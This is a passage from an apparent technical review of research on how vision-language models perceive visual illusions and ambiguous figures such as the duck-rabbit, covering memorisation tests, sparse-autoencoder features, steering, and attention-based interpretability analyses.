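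One of their pictures was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the fake version, the circle that looks larger really is larger. The researchers asked separately how the circles looked and which was actually bigger. On 28 genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then tested each model on fake versions of the illusions it had got right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 3 of 21 fakes, and Claude 3.5 for none of 17. In nearly all the other cases, the models described the appearance correctly but got the actual sizes or colours wrong. People's most common answers were correct for all the fakes.

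Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on variants of 27 illusions. They altered each picture so that the correct answer changed, and made matching controls without the parts that cause the illusion. A model scored a point only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" The score for GPT-5 fell from 91.7% on the original illusions to 4.5% on the altered ones. On the controls, it fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. The researchers summarised this by dividing one fall by the other:

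R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

Sun and colleagues interpret an R above 1 as a sign that a model is answering from memory instead of from the picture. However, GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the changes in the controls, which contained no illusion. The surrounding circles might also distort the encoder's estimate of size, which would raise R even if the model had no memory of the famous figure. For Qwen models, by contrast, R was below 1, and Sun and colleagues attribute these models' errors mainly to limits in visual processing.

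A test of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, separates recognition from the effect of the picture more directly. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a reversed version, in which the misleading parts favoured the other answer, and a control without them. For questions with two sides, such as which line looks longer, Watanabe counted how often the answer followed the misleading parts:

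D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other)

Here n_illusion is the number of answers naming the side the illusion favours, and n_other is the number naming the opposite side. A model that always answers "top" gets D = 0.5, because the reversal moves the illusion to the other side.

When asked about the physical facts, the models rarely gave the illusory answer (0.4% to 13% of answers, depending on the model and its settings). When asked how the picture looked, they often gave it, even after the prompt stated the true answer. In that case, with extended reasoning on, D for Sonnet was 0.85, so its answers about appearance depended largely on what was in the picture. Sonnet may have learned which arrangements people describe as looking longer or brighter, so this doesn't mean that it has the same illusion as people.

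Recognising a familiar illusion had a separate effect on the models' answers. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusion, the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of cases. They also reported a spiral or apparent movement in control versions of three other figures. For the "rotating snakes", a still picture that seems to turn, the models reported rotation in the control in at least 92% of cases. But with reasoning switched on, Sonnet almost always gave the direction that the brightness pattern of the real illusion predicts (D = 0.99). The models seem to report movement because they recognise the figure, and to take the direction from the details of the picture.

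Choosing less familiar pictures is another way to limit memorisation. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs of illusions in everyday scenes and wrote over 3,000 questions about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%, compared with 33% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. Gemini and GPT-5.5 did best on photographs in which one object resembles another, with 68% and 69%. Those photographs are the closest in the collection to bistable pictures, but only one of their two readings is correct. The collection came from a web search for optical illusions, so some of the photographs may have been in the training data.

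We can infer little from these results about how current frontier models read a duck-rabbit. Watanabe excluded ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer, which the other tests also require. But the same kind of control would work for bistable pictures. An experimenter could redraw the duck-rabbit without the rabbit's mouth and with a more definite bill, keeping the pose and line style. If people no longer saw a rabbit but a model still mentioned one, the model would be answering from recognition of the original figure. When Takatsuki and colleagues asked their LLaVA models to describe the original duck-rabbit, none identified it as an illusion, although a model may have learned something from a famous picture without naming it.

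### Captions with one reading, or neither

Agate studied the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 and looked for both readings of each picture inside its encoder. The 83 pictures were all 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues, 53 from AmbiBench and one newly drawn Necker cube. LLaVA wrote 40 captions per picture, 3,320 in total, in response to "What is in this image?" or "Describe this image". A separate language model sorted the captions by which reading they described, and its labels matched a human check on at least 95% of a small sample.

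If P(A) and P(B) are the shares of captions that give each reading, the dominance score is

dominance = |P(A) − P(B)|

The score is 1 if every caption gives the same reading, and 0 if the two readings are equally common or no caption gives either. It averaged 0.56. For 38 pictures, including the duck-rabbits, it was above 0.5 and fewer than a fifth of the captions gave neither reading. Agate calls these default-dominant. For another ten pictures, at least 95% of captions gave neither reading. For example, LLaVA would describe a Necker cube as a wireframe drawing of a cube without saying whether the view was from above or below. The other 35 pictures fell between these groups.

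Agate then asked LLaVA about those ten pictures with a question that named both readings, such as "Is this a cube viewed from above or from below?" LLaVA now chose a reading for every picture. For seven, including four drawings of the young-old woman, at least 70% of the answers gave the same reading, a pattern Agate calls force-dominant. For the other three, all Necker cubes, the answers split almost evenly, which Agate calls force-balanced.

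Agate takes this as evidence that the model had information about the readings that it didn't express in its captions, but the answers alone don't show this. A model asked to choose between two options may pick one even if the picture gives no evidence for either, as the monochrome images in the 2024 study suggest. Guessing would also produce an even split. The seven uneven splits could come from the pictures, or from a preference for a particular word or for the option named first. Reversing the order of the options and asking the same question about a blank image would help separate these explanations.

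The captions that gave neither reading were often good descriptions. "A line drawing of a person" is correct for the young-old woman without specifying her age. The duck-rabbit is harder to describe naturally without naming an animal. Differences between the groups may therefore reflect what captions usually mention as well as how the model handles ambiguity.

### Building a set of features for each reading

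To look for both readings, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 22 of CLIP, the encoder layer whose output LLaVA uses. The autoencoder had a dictionary of 65,536 features, up to 32 of which could be active on a patch, and its reconstructions explained 93% of the variance in new activations.

Agate sorted the bistable pictures into six groups and collected unambiguous controls for each reading, such as plain ducks and plain rabbits. Most groups had 21 to 27 controls per reading. Agate then looked for features that distinguished the two sets of controls, using AUROC. For a "rabbit" feature, this is the probability that a randomly chosen rabbit picture activates it more than a randomly chosen duck picture, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Features had to score at least 0.85, be active enough on the controls for their own reading, and distinguish those controls from random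 patches of web photographs. The best 15 features for each reading formed a "pool", and their median AUROC was at least 0.997 in every group.

These features separate the controls very well, but what they represent is less certain. An image generator made most of the animal controls and set them in ponds and fields. If the ducks were mostly in ponds and the rabbits in fields, some features could represent water or grass. The comparison with random photographs wouldn't exclude such features, because most random patches contain neither water nor grass. Agate shows the images that activate the features most, and these divide cleanly by reading, but features for typical backgrounds would produce the same division.

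### The tie-ranking error

An earlier version of this search produced thousands of features that appeared to distinguish the readings but were actually inactive. Agate traced them to the way a common piece of software ranks equal numbers. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations. If R_B is the sum of the ranks of the n_B rabbit pictures and n_A is the number of duck pictures, then

AUROC = (R_B − n_B(n_B + 1)/2) / (n_A n_B)

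For example, suppose a feature is zero on two duck pictures and two rabbit pictures. All four values tie, so each picture should get the average rank of 2.5. R_B is then 5, and AUROC is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5, which is chance level. The original code instead ranked equal values in table order. The ducks came first, so they got ranks 1 and 2, and the rabbits got 3 and 4. This raised R_B to 7 and AUROC to (7 − 3)/4 = 1, so the inactive feature appeared to separate rabbits from ducks perfectly.

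More than 99% of the values from a TopK autoencoder are zero, so this affected a large part of the dictionary. In the duck-rabbit group, 9,848 features seemed selective for rabbits and 208 for ducks. In the six groups, the reading listed second had 46 to 79 times as many apparent features as the one listed first. Giving tied values their average rank removed the imbalance. The program gave no warning and the scores looked plausible, so Agate found the error only by inspecting the images for individual features. A simple check is to swap the order of the two classes in the table and see whether the result changes.

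### How much co-activation is unusual?

Agate could compare both pools for 69 of the bistable pictures. For each picture, Agate averaged the activation of the 15 features in each pool and counted the pool as active if this average exceeded its median on controls for the opposite reading. The rabbit pool, for example, had to be more active than it was on the median picture of a plain duck. Both pools were active in 50 of the 69 pictures, or 72%. Agate calls this superposition and concludes that the encoder usually represents both readings.

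The threshold is low. Because it is a median, about half of the plain ducks activate the rabbit pool enough to exceed it. That half would also pass the test for ducks, because the duck features separate ducks from rabbits almost perfectly, so these unambiguous pictures would count as showing both animals. The share could be smaller if many of the control values are tied at zero, but then any activity in a bistable picture would be enough to pass.

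The right comparison for 72% is therefore about 50%, which would be 34 or 35 of the 69 pictures. If the pictures were independent and each had an even chance of passing, the probability of 50 or more passes would be about 1 in 5,000 or less. They are not fully independent, since several are versions of the same drawing, but the overall excess is probably real, though it is not spread evenly across the groups.

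| Group | Pictures | Both pools active | Expected if half pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Necker cube | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Young-old woman | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Hidden face | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Face-vase | 16 | 7 | 8 |
| Schroeder stairs | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 69 | 50 | 34.5 |

Both pools were active in 32 of the 34 pictures in the top three groups. In the other three groups, both were active in 18 of 35, or 51%, which is the rate expected for unambiguous pictures. This is some evidence of co-activation for the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and the young-old woman, but there is almost none for the Rubin vase and similar pictures. The group for the Schroeder stairs, a drawing of a staircase that can also look upside down, had only four pictures, and only eight controls for one of the readings, so its results show very little either way.

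Even a score of 12 out of 12 doesn't show that the encoder represents a rabbit in the duck-rabbit. The drawing could activate both pools slightly because it contains an animal's eye and outline, or because drawings activate these features differently from the generated photographs. Agate acknowledges that the study has no baseline with random features or with shuffled labels for the two readings. If pools of random features with similar activity also passed on most duck-rabbits, co-activation would have little to do with ducks and rabbits.

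A count based on a stricter threshold would also be much easier to interpret than 72%. If a pool had to exceed its activation on 95% of the opposite controls, only about 5% of plain ducks would exceed the rabbit threshold. The actual rate could be measured on controls not used to choose the features or set the threshold.

### Steering the encoder

Agate then tested whether the features influence the captions. Agate averaged the directions of each reading's 15 features, multiplied the average by a strength between 0.5 and 16, and added the result to the patch tokens at layer 22. LLaVA wrote one caption per picture at each strength. To keep the captions fluent, Agate rejected any strength that raised their perplexity by more than 20%. Perplexity is a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.

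The table shows how many captions had the intended reading, for pictures where both pools were active. In the hidden-face pictures, a background such as trees forms a face.

| Pictures | Steered towards | Before steering | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit (12) | Rabbit | At most 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden face (10) | Face | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
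| Hidden face (10) | Background | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Young-old woman (7) | Young | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young-old woman (7) | Old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest strength, steering towards the rabbit produced rabbit captions for four of the twelve duck-rabbits. But two of the captions already mentioned a rabbit at the lowest strength, so raising the strength 32-fold added only two. If the captions were independent, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about a third of the time. The captions also failed the fluency check at a strength of 8 but easily passed at 16, which suggests that one caption per picture is too few. Agate had used 40 per picture to measure the default reading, and sampling 40 here would show whether steering changes the probability of "rabbit" in pictures whose caption still says "duck".

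For the hidden faces, steering towards the face raised the number of face captions from three to six, but steering towards the background never produced more background captions than the five LLaVA wrote without steering. Agate describes this as a partial success in both directions, but only the number of face captions increased.

Steering produced no caption containing "young" or "old" for any of the seven young-old woman pictures. It did change other details, and at the highest strength captions described an exaggerated eyelash and a feather-like hair accessory. The altered activations therefore affected what the language model wrote. Agate interprets the missing age words as evidence that the language model prevents a choice that the encoder makes available.

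Steering may also have been too weak, or the features may have represented something other than age, such as hair and clothing that differed between the controls. According to the text, fluency broke down before the reading changed, but all the reported scores for these pictures passed the check, so Agate could have tested higher strengths. The question also matters, because LLaVA can describe a woman in a drawing without giving her age, however strong the evidence is. Asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" during steering would be a better test, since Agate had already found that LLaVA answers this kind of question. If steering towards "old" made that answer more common, the choice would depend on evidence from the encoder after all.

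The study also labels this group inconsistently. In the forced-choice test, the young-old women in the set of ten were force-dominant and only the Necker cubes were force-balanced, but the abstract and the account of the steering experiment call the young-old women force-balanced. The steering experiment therefore included no picture on which the forced answers had split evenly. The study contrasts a default-dominant group that steering can change with a force-balanced group that it cannot, but the two groups are actually duck-rabbits and young-old women, which differ in many other ways.

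### Whether the choice comes after the encoder

Agate concludes that LLaVA settles on a reading after the encoder. The forced-choice question must have its effect there, since the encoder never receives the prompt, but the conclusion doesn't explain why LLaVA prefers the duck when the prompt favours neither animal.

Co-activation doesn't explain that preference either, because a pool counts as active no matter how far it exceeds its threshold. Both animals may be present in the encoder's output, with the duck much stronger. A language model that gave both the same weight would then output "duck", and the encoder would have determined the outcome even though both pools were active. Agate's conclusion holds only if pictures with equally strong duck and rabbit evidence produce mostly duck captions. Researchers could test this by plotting the share of duck captions against the difference in strength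 between the pools. They would first need to put the pools on a common scale, for instance by dividing each pool's activation by its average on controls for its own reading.

Panagopoulou and colleagues found that rotating a picture could change the preferred reading while the labels and prompt stayed the same. In a model like LLaVA, the language model then receives the same input except for the encoder's output. That output must therefore contain the information that changes the answer, whether or not any particular pool of features detects it. The rabbit captions that Agate obtained by steering would be further evidence that the encoder influences the reading, if they recur with more samples.

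Some failures may also begin in the encoder. *SemVink* (2025), a study of pictures with hidden content, links models' difficulties to encoder limitations and redundant patterns in the features. If the encoder never detects a hidden face, the language model receives no evidence for that reading. This may apply to the face-vase pictures, where co-activation was no more common than in unambiguous pictures. However, Agate's features could also have missed a face that the encoder did detect.

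As Agate notes, the results come from one model and one training run of the sparse autoencoder, and individual features often behave differently when the autoencoder is retrained. The duck-rabbit results could mean that the language model simply follows the stronger evidence, or that it adds its own bias toward ducks. To tell which, researchers would need to trace the evidence for each animal through the language model's layers to the output word.

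## How a language model settles on one reading

Takatsuki and colleagues traced the evidence for each animal through LLaVA's language model to the word it produces. They used the Harper's version of the duck-rabbit and their 50 generated anagrams. For each anagram, they made three comparison pictures in the same style, one with a duck and a rabbit side by side and two with a single animal each. All five LLaVA models share the same kind of CLIP encoder, so most of the differences between them arise after the encoder.

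### What shifts the report

The researchers turned Harper's drawing one degree at a time, and a slight turn made the rabbit more probable than the duck. For each anagram, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the probabilities of the two animals and took the angle where it crossed 50% as the boundary. When the picture showed two separate animals, the duck was still the more probable first word at every angle tested. Rotation therefore doesn't favour rabbits in general, and the reversal seems to depend on both animals sharing one shape.

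A red circle, 48 pixels across, had a more local effect. It shifted the model towards "rabbit" when it was near the rabbit's mouth and towards "duck" when it was near the bill. The resulting map resembles one that Hsu and Chen made by recording where people look when they see each animal. Among models with other encoders, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 also shifted towards "rabbit" when the circle was near the mouth, but the maps for Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP matched the human one less clearly. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be unusually responsive to red circles, which other researchers had already used to direct its attention.

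The researchers also added hints to the question. Letter hints such as "It starts with 'r'" had the strongest effect. Hints about meaning, such as "It's terrestrial" or "It's Easter", had weaker effects that varied between models. SmolVLM hardly responded to either kind. Its strongest letter hint changed the probability of the rabbit by less than 0.01, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.4 in the other three non-LLaVA models.

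Negating a hint often failed to reverse its effect. "It doesn't start with 'd'" had little effect, and "It's not Easter" did not turn the models towards the duck. But "not avian" and "not terrestrial" often did push the answer the opposite way. Some hints may therefore work partly through the associations of a single word, regardless of what the sentence means.

### From patches to words

LLaVA-1.5 represents the picture as 576 image tokens, and the logit lens can turn any of them into probabilities for words. For image token j and word w, Takatsuki and colleagues took the highest probability in any layer ℓ of the language model:

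c_j(w) = max over ℓ of p_ℓ(w | token j)

A token counted as bird-dominant or rabbit-dominant if this value exceeded 0.1 for the corresponding word. The duck-rabbit image produced both kinds. Setting the tokens for one animal to zero almost eliminated that animal from the model's answer, so the answer depends on those tokens.

Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between the two kinds. The difference in their numbers, n_bird − n_rabbit, broadly followed the difference between the final logits. This fits a simple account in which the picture supplies more evidence for one animal and the language model's output follows that evidence. In the terms used earlier, such a change affects the evidence e(x) but not the weight on it or any added constant.

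The same plot could help explain why the models prefer the duck in the upright drawing. If the language model adds a preference for birds, "bird" should still lead when the two kinds of patch are equally common. The comparison would be rough, because counting patches doesn't measure how strongly each one supports its animal. The logit lens also uses the language model's output vocabulary, so a general preference for the word "bird" could affect which patches exceed the threshold.

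Direct logit attribution in LLaVA-1.5-7B shows that the logits for both animals rise sharply from about layer 20 of 32 and compete until the end. Attention contributes strongly in layers 20 to 26, and most of that contribution comes from image tokens. In the final layers, some MLPs raise the logits and others lower them. The heads with the largest effect on the difference between the two animals' logits attend to parts of the drawing that fit one animal or the other.

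However, attention maps can be misleading. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. A head's contribution to the answer did not necessarily match how strongly it attended to the image. Blocking heads one at a time also revealed little. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

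The researchers therefore blocked many different groups of heads from receiving image information and fitted a linear model to the results:

π(x) ≈ Σₕ θₕxₕ + b

Here π is the rescaled logit of the correct object, xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and θₕ is the head's estimated contribution. The formula explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model. The important heads were in the middle and late layers, and a small group of them could often reproduce most of the logit. Eliminating the logit required blocking many more heads, which suggests that some heads are redundant. Removing one head that carries evidence for the rabbit may therefore have little effect, as with removing a single feature.

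### Why the answer names one animal

A model that has evidence for two animals could list both. Takatsuki and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step (eight in this case) and extends them all. They calculated beam mass, the share of the eight finished answers' total probability that belonged to answers naming more than one animal.

LLaVA-1.5-7B named both animals in the anagrams only about 10% of the time near the boundary angle, where neither animal had a clear advantage, and less often at other angles. Even after the researchers began the answer with "I see a bird", ending the sentence was more probable than continuing with "and". For pictures of a duck beside a rabbit, the models named both animals at least 98% of the time, so they can list two animals that appear separately.

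One explanation is that the models treat the drawing as a single object with two possible identities. To test this, the researchers asked the models how many objects were in the image. They also included the raven-bear, a figure-ground picture in which two animals are easier to see. The table gives the probability of the answer "1" and the beam mass for answers with more than one animal.

| Model | Anagrams: "1" | Anagrams: several animals | Raven-bear: "1" | Raven-bear: several animals |
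|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.88 | 12% | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.89 | 3% | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna | 0.99 | 0% | 0.60 | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral | 0.96 | 0% | 0.94 | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.84 | 0% |

The two models that most clearly counted one object in the raven-bear never named both animals. The other three often did, although their counts varied considerably. Five models in two clusters can't show much about the exact relationship between counting and naming, so the researchers also took one image token at a time from a picture with two separate animals and inserted it into the run on the ambiguous picture. A few tokens raised both the logit of "2" relative to "1" and the logit of "and" relative to a full stop.

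This result links counting and naming, but does not show that one causes the other. A token from a picture with two animals may add evidence for a second animal, which would raise both measures independently. However, the influential tokens were mostly not the ones that read as "bird" or "rabbit". They may instead carry information about the whole scene. Kim and colleagues likewise found that some background tokens contributed to naming the main object. In the Llama 3 model, other tokens affected "and" while hardly changing the count, so something besides the number of objects must also affect "and".

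A hint in the prompt can weaken the preference for one animal. When the prompt stated "There are two animals," the beam mass for several animals rose to 37–56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models and to 13–19% in several others. Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 hardly changed. Giving the same hint with a picture of a single duck would help to interpret this result. If the models again named two animals, the hint would be adding an animal that isn't in the picture.

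### The route of a verbal hint

Each token in LLaVA's language model can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The question comes after the image, so a hint in the question cannot change the image tokens, but it can change how later text tokens use them.

Takatsuki and colleagues expected hints to work through attention. In an attention head, text token i has a query vector qᵢ and each image token j has a key kⱼ. The weight that the text token gives to the image token is

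Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key. A hint that favours the rabbit could act as a direct form of selection by changing the queries so that text tokens give more weight to the patches around the mouth.

To test this, the researchers ran the model with a useful letter hint and with an uninformative one, such as "It starts with 'x'". They inserted the queries from the second run into the first, but only where text tokens attended to image tokens. The swap accounted for only about 3% of the hint's effect, and its effect was negligible for rotation and the red circle. Two other LLaVA models gave similar results, but the method did not work with the remaining two because their attention heads share keys and values differently.

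Most of the effect travelled through the text. The researchers replaced activations layer by layer and found that information about the hint moved from its letter to the final token mainly in layers 15 to 20. MLPs in earlier layers also had strong indirect effects. The hint therefore reaches the final token shortly before most of the image evidence does. Kim and colleagues found the same order for ordinary photographs, with information from the question reaching the last few tokens of the prompt before image information did.

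### A weight or a constant?

The two kinds of patch support the first part of the argument for selection, that the picture activates evidence for both animals in the language model and that the model's report depends on this evidence. But the hint seems to work more by addition, strengthening the evidence for one animal. Changing the queries did not have the large effect we would expect if the hint made the model search the picture differently.

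The hint could still affect which image evidence the model uses, through two routes that the query test does not cover. From about layer 20, the final token contains information about both the hint and the picture, so a later MLP could use the hint to increase the effect of the rabbit evidence. Image information may also reach other text tokens first, and the hint could change how the final token reads those. "It's Easter" may also work differently from the letter hints that the researchers traced, because it concerns the animal rather than spelling.

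The control with single animals is consistent with both selection and an added constant. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letter hints raised the probability of the favoured animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 in ambiguous pictures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 in pictures of the other animal. This gap appears to favour selection, but an added constant can produce the same pattern in probabilities, as the earlier clear-duck example showed.

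Competition from other words makes probabilities still less informative. With pictures of a rabbit, the hint "It starts with 'd'" reduced rabbit answers, but the probability went mainly to "deer", "dog" and "donkey". Adding a constant to the score of every word beginning with "d" would have the same effect. "Duck" would gain as much as the others but remain improbable, because a picture of a rabbit would give more support to other mammals than to a duck.

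This detail is hard to explain by selection alone. If the hint only increased the weight on duck evidence, it should have little effect on a picture that contains none. But the hint changed the answer substantially, and the odds of "duck" against "rabbit" probably rose because "rabbit" lost so much probability. Either the hint added something to words with the right first letter, or it suppressed words with the wrong one. Comparing "duck" with a third word such as "cat" would not separate these explanations, because both predict that "duck" gains on "cat". To tell them apart, the researchers would need the raw logits, measured against a suitable baseline.

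The picture still limits what a hint can do. A constant for words beginning with "d" doesn't favor "duck" over "deer", so that choice depends on evidence from the image. Human perception may combine influences in a similar way. Takatsuki and colleagues cite a study by Intaitė and colleagues in which visual and contextual influences on how people see ambiguous figures were partly independent and roughly additive.

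The rotated anagrams already provide many levels of evidence for each animal, so researchers could use them for the test described earlier. They would give the same hint at every angle and plot the shift in log-odds. Hints about meaning would need separate plots.

### When the picture contradicts what a model has learned

A learned expectation is easier to identify when the picture contradicts it than when the picture supports both answers, as the duck-rabbit does. For *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues made 575 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and 877 pictures with reversed sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. They asked models either "What color is this strawberry?", which requires looking at the picture, or "What color are most strawberries?", which requires general knowledge.

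The three models answered the first kind of question correctly 82% to 84% of the time when the colours were altered. On the second kind, they were correct 84% to 87% of the time with ordinary pictures but only 38% to 47% of the time with altered ones. When asked about the colour of most strawberries, they often gave the colour in the picture instead of the one they had learned.

Models can also follow their expectations instead of the picture. *Seeing or Knowing?* tested three models on altered animals, including some with the wrong number of legs, and accuracy was close to zero. It also tested six models on a broader collection of 3,049 examples. Without further training, the models tended to follow the picture for colour and size, but relied on their expectations for number, weight, and time or place.

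In the leg-counting cases, the researchers checked whether the language model had lost the information about the legs before it answered. They trained an image generator to reconstruct ordinary photographs from the model's final-layer image tokens, then gave it tokens from the altered pictures. Human judges found the unusual number of legs in 93% to 98% of the reconstructions. Since the generator was trained only on ordinary photographs, it probably did not add the extra legs.

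The information was therefore still present, but it may not have been available where the model needed it. The final-layer image tokens do not affect the answer, because the answer's last attention step reads image tokens from the layer before. A generator with its own trainable network may also extract information that the language model cannot easily use. The result shows that the encoder did not lose all information about the legs, but not whether the model had trouble retrieving that information, counting, or overcoming the expectation.

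Researchers disagree about whether the image or the model's prior knowledge takes effect first. Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens on questions about most objects. In LLaVA-NeXT, the expected colour usually became more probable in the middle to late layers, before the colour in the picture overtook it near the end. The leading answer changed at least once in 58% of the colour examples, compared with 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

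Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, reached the opposite conclusion. They copied activations between runs with the two kinds of question and found that visual information could change the answer 3 to 19 layers earlier than the expectation could. The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Golovanevsky and colleagues included many cases where the model finally gave the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues kept only cases where each question produced its intended answer, so under the general question the model's answer always matched the expectation. The order may depend on which answer the model finally gives, as well as on the method.

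### Moving a model between picture and expectation

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used unfinished sentences instead of questions. Given the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a probability of 78%. When they added a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

They measured which parts of the model favoured each word. Attention layers tended to favour the picture, and MLPs tended to favour the learned answer. The researchers picked the 20 heads that most favoured each side. In LLaVA-NeXT, heads on the side of the picture gave 61% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 29% for heads on the side of the expectation. They then changed the attention weights at the final token:

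A_image → (1 − λ) A_image, in heads favouring the picture

A_text → (1 + λ) A_text, in heads favouring the expectation

A positive λ strengthens the expectation, which raised the share of expected answers in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to 74% across several hundred examples. A negative λ strengthens the picture and lowered that share to 16%. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had little effect. The intervention resembles selection because it multiplies existing contributions, although it changes the weights on both the expectation and the picture at once.

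The researchers also removed image patches by setting them to zero. Removing the 10% to 30% of patches that received the most attention from the picture's heads markedly increased the share of expected answers, which levelled off at around 80% as they removed more. Removing random patches made little difference. Once the evidence for "sun" is gone, the model returns to "moon", which the sentence and the weights can produce without the picture. The model produces that answer by addition, as defined earlier.

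Lietzow and colleagues looked for heads whose removal would have the reverse effect. They paired an altered picture with a question about what colour the object "usually" has, and removed the heads that helped produce the learned answer. This changed 68% to 96% of those answers to the colour in the picture. When the question was about the object in the picture, removing the same heads changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers. A few late heads produced the answer word directly, while others mainly influenced what information later parts of the model received.

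Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow vision by default and need an active override to use learned knowledge. Their method may exaggerate this difference, because they found the heads by changing the question while keeping the picture fixed, and some of those heads may respond to the word "usually" instead of resolving a conflict. When they instead changed the picture and kept the question fixed, removing the selected heads affected 1.8% to 40.6% of visual answers. The effect was still smaller than for learned answers, but it shows that visual answers can also depend on particular heads.

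In further tests on stranger scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, removing heads changed 38% to 59% of learned answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, but removing heads changed a larger share of learned answers in all five models.

Golovanevsky and colleagues controlled the balance by steering. They averaged the difference between activations for "this" and "most" questions and added the result to the final token in several consecutive layers:

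S = average of (h_this − h_most)

h → h + S, to favour the picture

h → h − S, to favour the expectation

*Seeing or Knowing?* instead learned a single direction u, with length 1, and replaced the activation's component along it with a fixed value c:

h → h − (u · h)u + cu

One value of c favoured the picture and another favoured the model's expectation. An example counted as a success only if the model followed the picture in one run and its expectation in another. With written instructions alone, the original models succeeded on 14.7% of examples on average. The learned direction raised the success rate to 37.7% without any instructions, while a random direction gave 5.9%. Additional training raised the rate to 52.7%.

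| Study | Intervention | Towards the picture | Towards the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues, colour | Add an average difference | 90–94% of targeted answers changed | 46–57% changed |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues, size | Add an average difference | 67–86% changed | 28–52% changed |
| Ortu and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT | Reweight 40 heads | Expected answers fell from 27% to 16% | Expected answers rose from 27% to 74% |
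| Lietzow and colleagues, colour | Remove heads for the learned answer | 68–96% of learned answers changed | Not the aim of the intervention |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each study started from different examples and counted a different outcome. For example, Ortu and colleagues could shift few more of LLaVA-NeXT's answers towards the picture, since only 27% followed the expectation to begin with.

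A fixed vector added to the activations can act like an instruction to use the picture, without adding a reading in the sense used here. The same vector S can make a model answer "blue" for one picture and "orange" for another, so the picture still determines the colour. Later layers respond to the vector by giving more weight to whatever evidence is in the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, steering also increased attention to image tokens, by much more than changing the question did.

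This differs from the letter hints for the duck-rabbit, whose effect hardly depended on attention to the image. A question about "this" strawberry or "most" strawberries indicates which source to use, whereas "It starts with 'r'" favours particular words. The mechanism for selecting the source also varies between models. Lietzow and colleagues found that Qwen and LLaVA shifted attention between image and text, while PaliGemma attended to the image about equally for both questions and changed what information the heads passed on.

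Models' use of written evidence was easier to control than their use of pictures. When *Seeing or Knowing?* replaced each altered picture with a sentence stating the same fact, the models followed the evidence 73.9% of the time, up from 45.7% with pictures. They were about equally good at ignoring either source when told to (69.5% for sentences and 68.9% for pictures). The comparison favours text because the sentence states the unusual fact outright, while a model has to work it out from the picture.

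### Switching, looking again and larger models

Takatsuki and colleagues did not test whether a model's reading alternates over time, as a person's can. LLaVA encodes the picture once, so getting a different answer by asking again or resampling does not show that its reading has switched. The researchers suggest rotating a drawing gradually in one direction and then the other. If a model with its earlier answers in context switches from naming one animal to naming the other at different angles in the two sequences, its previous reading has affected the next one.

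Another proposed test uses two identical duck-rabbits. People find it easier to see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit when they think of a relation such as "duck eats rabbit". Researchers could give a model the same phrase and ask it to identify the animal on each side. This would test whether a hint can lead the model to interpret identical images differently, a result that a constant preference for one animal could not produce by itself.

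Models that can crop or zoom into an image would allow tests closer to human viewing. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest DeepEyes, which can choose new visual evidence while it works. If it zoomed in on the bill, then on the mouth, and changed its answer, researchers could check whether the new view caused the change. But more views may not overcome a model's expectations. *Seeing What Is Actually There* gave open and closed models extra visual evidence about pictures that contradicted what they had learned. This helped in some settings, but not reliably.

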